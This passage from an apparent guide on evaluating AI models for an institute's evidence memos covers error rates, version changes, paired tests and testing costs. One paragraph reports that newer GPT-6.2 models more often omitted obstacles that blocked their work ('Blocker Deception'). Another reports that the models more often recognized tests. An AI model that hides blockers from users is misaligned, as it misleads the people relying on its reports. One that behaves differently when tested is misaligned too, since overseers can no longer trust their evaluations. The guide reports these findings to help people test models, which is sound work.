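Dividing the work also requires models with different strengths, and a way to tell in advance which one suits a request. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of recognizing the real problem in office tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47, but both passed only about 26 of the same tasks. Together they could have passed 82 if each task had gone to the right model. In the Colombian test, by contrast, the models ranked much the same in all ten areas of law, so a firm would gain little by using one model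 for tax and another for labour law.

The last option is to keep doing the work without a model. Suppose a model saves ten minutes per answer, worth $10,000 per 1,000 answers, and the errors staff make when writing answers themselves cost $3,000. Deployment then pays only if the model's errors and repairs cost less than $13,000. With the lookup, they cost $9,210 for Model B and $15,070 for Model A, so only Model B is worth deploying. If the lookup catches only 3% of citation errors, as it might in Colombian law, both models cost far more than $13,000.

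The institute should also measure how much time the model saves. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that AI-drafted replies could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). Models with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Before signing a contract, the institute should run the model on real requests for a few weeks with all its checks in place, and record staff time as well as errors.

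## Keeping a profile current

A profile describes one configuration, on one set of requests, at one time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, appeared on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, less than eleven weeks later. An office that retested only every six months would either keep using an outdated version or run versions it had never tested.

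### What makes a profile obsolete

A new model version is the easiest change to notice, because it usually comes with a new name and an announcement. A provider can also change a service without announcing it, for example by updating the model behind an existing name or running it at lower precision. The institute may also make changes itself, such as rewriting the instructions, lowering the reasoning effort to save money or connecting a new search tool. In HalluHard, adding search reversed the ranking of two models on research questions.

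A setting can change between versions of a model even if its name stays the same. Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) lists what it cost to have several models draw a pelican on a bicycle. At maximum effort, the cost rose from 63 cents with GPT-6 Astra to 89 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. The price per token (a piece of text, often shorter than a word) had fallen by a fifth, so the newer model must have written about 75% more. At "high" effort, it wrote about 20% less than the older model. These are single drawings, but they suggest that "maximum effort" can mean different amounts of reasoning in two versions.

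A profile can also go out of date when the work or the facts change. If staff start asking for comparisons of ten papers instead of single figures, the old error rates no longer cover most of what they do. A model that learned last year's vaccination schedule will start making errors when the schedule changes, even though the model is the same. If the tester forgets to update the answer key, the test will count the new, correct schedule as an error.

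### Newer versions, better and worse

Naser's citation audit includes two pairs of older and newer models from the same developer.

| | GPT-4o-mini → GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 3.5 → Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, main rule | 45.3% → 11.4% | 48.8% → 56.8% |
| Hallucinated, looser rule | 16.7% → 9.3% | 19.2% → 22.8% |
| Citations given | 7,824 → 3,555 | 7,745 → 6,834 |
| Times others had cited the median confirmed paper | 743 → 1,036 | 743 → 362 |

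The GPT model improved by 34 points under the stricter rule but by only seven under the looser one. The Haiku model got worse by eight points under the stricter rule and by four under the looser one. Naser concludes that a newer version doesn't guarantee more accurate citations.

The GPT improvement may be smaller still, because some requests let the models choose papers from a supplied list. Suppose each model took about 3,030 citations from the list, and all of them were sound. Then 406 of GPT-5-mini's other 525 citations would be hallucinated, or 77%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini, and the improvement would disappear. This assumption is extreme, and it fails for Haiku 4.5, which would have more hallucinated citations than citations from outside the list. Either some choices from the list also failed the rule, or the models took fewer papers from it. A buyer should still compare the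 two GPT versions without the list task before expecting a fourfold improvement.

The confirmed papers that Haiku 4.5 cited were much less famous than those Haiku 3.5 cited. Models make more mistakes with obscure papers, so part of Haiku 4.5's higher error rate may come from which papers it cited. At the institute, the memo's subject limits which papers a model can cite, so the difference in error rates between the versions could be smaller.

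A new version can also get worse in one respect while its overall scores stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, a problem the system card covers under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. A software team that uses the same model through another program won't have such instructions unless it writes them.

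To check for such omissions, the institute could put a few unreadable files in its test library and count how many memos report them.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that similar alignment scores mean similar behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did, and Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time. The institute can guard against this by keeping requests in their original wording and checking a few live memos alongside the test.

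### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that tracks chatbots over time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It scores the answers on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
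- **Timeliness:** the information is current, and the chatbot recognizes when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording changes.
- **Civic responsibility:** answers on democratic questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation.

For the first report, staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied throughout the UK. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

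Asking the same question every day can help distinguish chance from a lasting change. If the answer keeps switching between right and wrong, the model may be guessing, or its search may be finding different pages. If the answer changes once and stays changed, the provider has probably altered the system, or a source has new information.

Asking the same questions every day makes an error rate only slightly more precise. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, asking 22 questions daily for 70 days gives only about as much precision as 27 independent answers per chatbot.

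### Two sets of requests and a log

Some providers offer a dated version name alongside a general name that moves to each new release. The institute should use the dated name, which engineers call pinning. Pinning keeps the model the same until the provider retires that version, but the library, the search tool and the host can still change.

The institute also needs two sets of test requests. One stays the same from test to test, so that a change in the questions won't be mistaken for a change in the model, as it could be when AA-Omniscience revised its question set. The institute should keep this set private and save every answer as well as the scores. The other is a fresh random sample of perhaps 100 requests from each quarter's log, because after a year the fixed set may no longer resemble the work. Comparing results on the two sets also gives a first clue to why the results changed.

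| Fixed set | Fresh set | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Same | More errors | Whether staff are asking for new kinds of work |
| More errors | More errors | Whether the model, search, library or judge has changed |
| More errors | Same | Whether the answer key is out of date |
| Fewer errors | Same | Whether someone tuned the instructions to the fixed set |

The judge model can change as well. The institute should keep about 150 hand-labelled answers and have the judge regrade them at every test. If its grades on those answers shift, the new error rates aren't comparable with the old ones.

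Between tests, running 30 requests a week can reveal a large unannounced change. The best requests are ones that the current system gets right every time in several runs, so that any failure stands out. If a change makes 10% of such answers wrong, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will fail. If it makes 2% wrong, the chance is only 45%.

Staff should also log each error they find after a memo goes out, with its category, date and configuration. The log can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed, but it can show a sudden rise. If staff normally log four misattributed claims a month and errors occur independently, a month with nine or more should happen by chance only about once in four years.

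The institute should decide in advance what will trigger a full retest. The triggers might include a new model version or search tool, a new kind of task, nine logged errors of that type in a month, any error of a kind the institute never allows, and the profile's expiry date. After a smaller change, such as a reworded instruction, it can rerun the fixed set first.

### Twelve newly wrong, four newly right

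Suppose the institute runs its current model version and a new one on the same 400 requests, with the same instructions and library, and finds errors in 28 of the current version's memos (7%) and 36 of the new one's (9%). Twelve memos went from right to wrong, four went from wrong to right, and the other 384 had the same result with both versions.

If the institute treated these as two unrelated samples, the result would look unremarkable. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time. But the versions answered the same requests, so the institute can look only at the 16 memos that changed. If the versions are equally good, each change is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is

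(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ = 2,517 / 65,536 = 3.8%

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads. A 12–4 split in the new version's favour would be just as surprising, so the usual test, called the exact McNemar test, doubles the result to 7.7%.

Since 7.7% is above the usual 5% threshold, the difference isn't statistically significant. The new version still may not be safe to install, because the plausible range runs from about no change to about four more faulty memos per hundred. The institute already has a system that works, so it could require evidence that an upgrade adds no more than two faulty memos per hundred. This version fails that rule, while one with eight memos newly wrong and eight newly right would just pass. A larger test would also give a clearer answer. With 800 requests and the same proportions, 24 memos would be newly wrong and eight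 newly right, and the 7.7% would fall to 0.7%.

Comparing errors by type may reveal more than comparing totals. Suppose nine memos gained a misattributed claim under the new version and none lost one. If both versions were equally prone to this error, a split that uneven, in either direction, would have a 0.4% chance of occurring. Multiplying by eight, to allow for the eight types of error on the category sheet, still gives only 3%. The institute could then keep the old version for evidence memos, or adopt the new one and have someone check each claim against its source.

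Some of the 16 changes may come from chance variation between runs, but such variation doesn't favour either version, so the test still works. Mistakes by the judge model are a bigger problem. A judge as accurate as the one Dasu and colleagues used would raise about 20 false alarms on each version's answers, more than the number of real changes. People should therefore confirm every flag before counting it.

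### A one-page record

Published error rates can change within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that on launch day OpenAI changed the published hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, and that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's before the change and nearly five times afterwards. The announcement gives each model's best score at any effort setting, so an office that uses one fixed setting may see more errors. On September 22, OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because of a misconfiguration.

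Early reviews may also describe a version of the model that customers never received. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that some early testers complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI believes that some reviewers tested the model before last-minute improvements were made.

The institute's own record should therefore include the date and exact settings along with the results. It can fit on one page, as in this invented example for the old version.

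| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task and owner | Evidence memos; library team |
| Test date | October 12–16, 2026 |
| Configuration | Dated model name, host, high effort, instructions version 7, search version 3, library as of October 12 |
| Sample | 400 requests drawn at random from the April–September log, one run each |
| Grading | Judge model and version; people confirmed every flag and read 100 of the memos that the judge passed |
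| Memos with any error | 28, or 7% (5–10%) |
| Memos by type of error | Misattributed claim 3% (2–5%), wrong figure 2% (1–4%), invented reference 0.5% (0.1–2%) |
| Not tested | Contracts; requests in French |
| Checks in use | Reference lookup; a reviewer finds each figure in the paper |
| Changes since the test | November 3: instructions version 8; on the fixed set, three memos newly wrong and four newly right |
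| Expiry | April 16, 2027, or when the provider retires the version, if that is sooner |

The line for what the institute did not test helps keep staff from applying the 7% to contracts. The error rates in an expired profile may still be right, but nobody should use them to justify fewer checks until someone has rerun the test.

### What testing costs, and when to borrow a profile

Running the model is usually the cheap part. Willison lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Sol at a quarter of those prices. If each request involves 30,000 tokens of papers and 3,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, 400 requests cost $144 with Astra and $36 with Sol. The effort setting can change these costs a great deal; in the pelican test, Astra cost nearly eight times as much at maximum effort as at high.

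Checking costs more. In the paired example, the judge would flag about 100 answers across the two versions. Confirming them at five minutes each would take just over eight hours and cost about $500 at $60 an hour.

A first profile costs far more than an update. Suppose people check 122 memos from each of four models, at 15 minutes a memo. That takes 122 hours and, at $60 an hour, costs $7,320. If the test leads the office to a model that makes four fewer errors per 100 memos, and each error costs $200, the office saves $8 a memo and recovers the cost of the test after 915 memos. An office that writes 200 memos a year would need more than four years to do that, and by then the model would be long out of date.

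An office of that size should usually rely on a shared profile, whether from a public benchmark, a professional association or a group of similar offices. Ten offices that agree on a configuration and a category sheet could contribute 40 requests each to build a test of 400. Before using the result, each office should check that the configuration matches its own and that the profile hasn't expired, then check about 60 of its own memos. If none has an error, the true rate is probably below 5%. If six have errors and the shared profile gives a rate of 2%, the profile doesn't fit that office's work.

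A shared profile isn't enough when a single error could do serious harm, or when an office's documents or language differ greatly from those in the test. If such an office can't afford its own test, it should have someone check every answer or do the work without a model.
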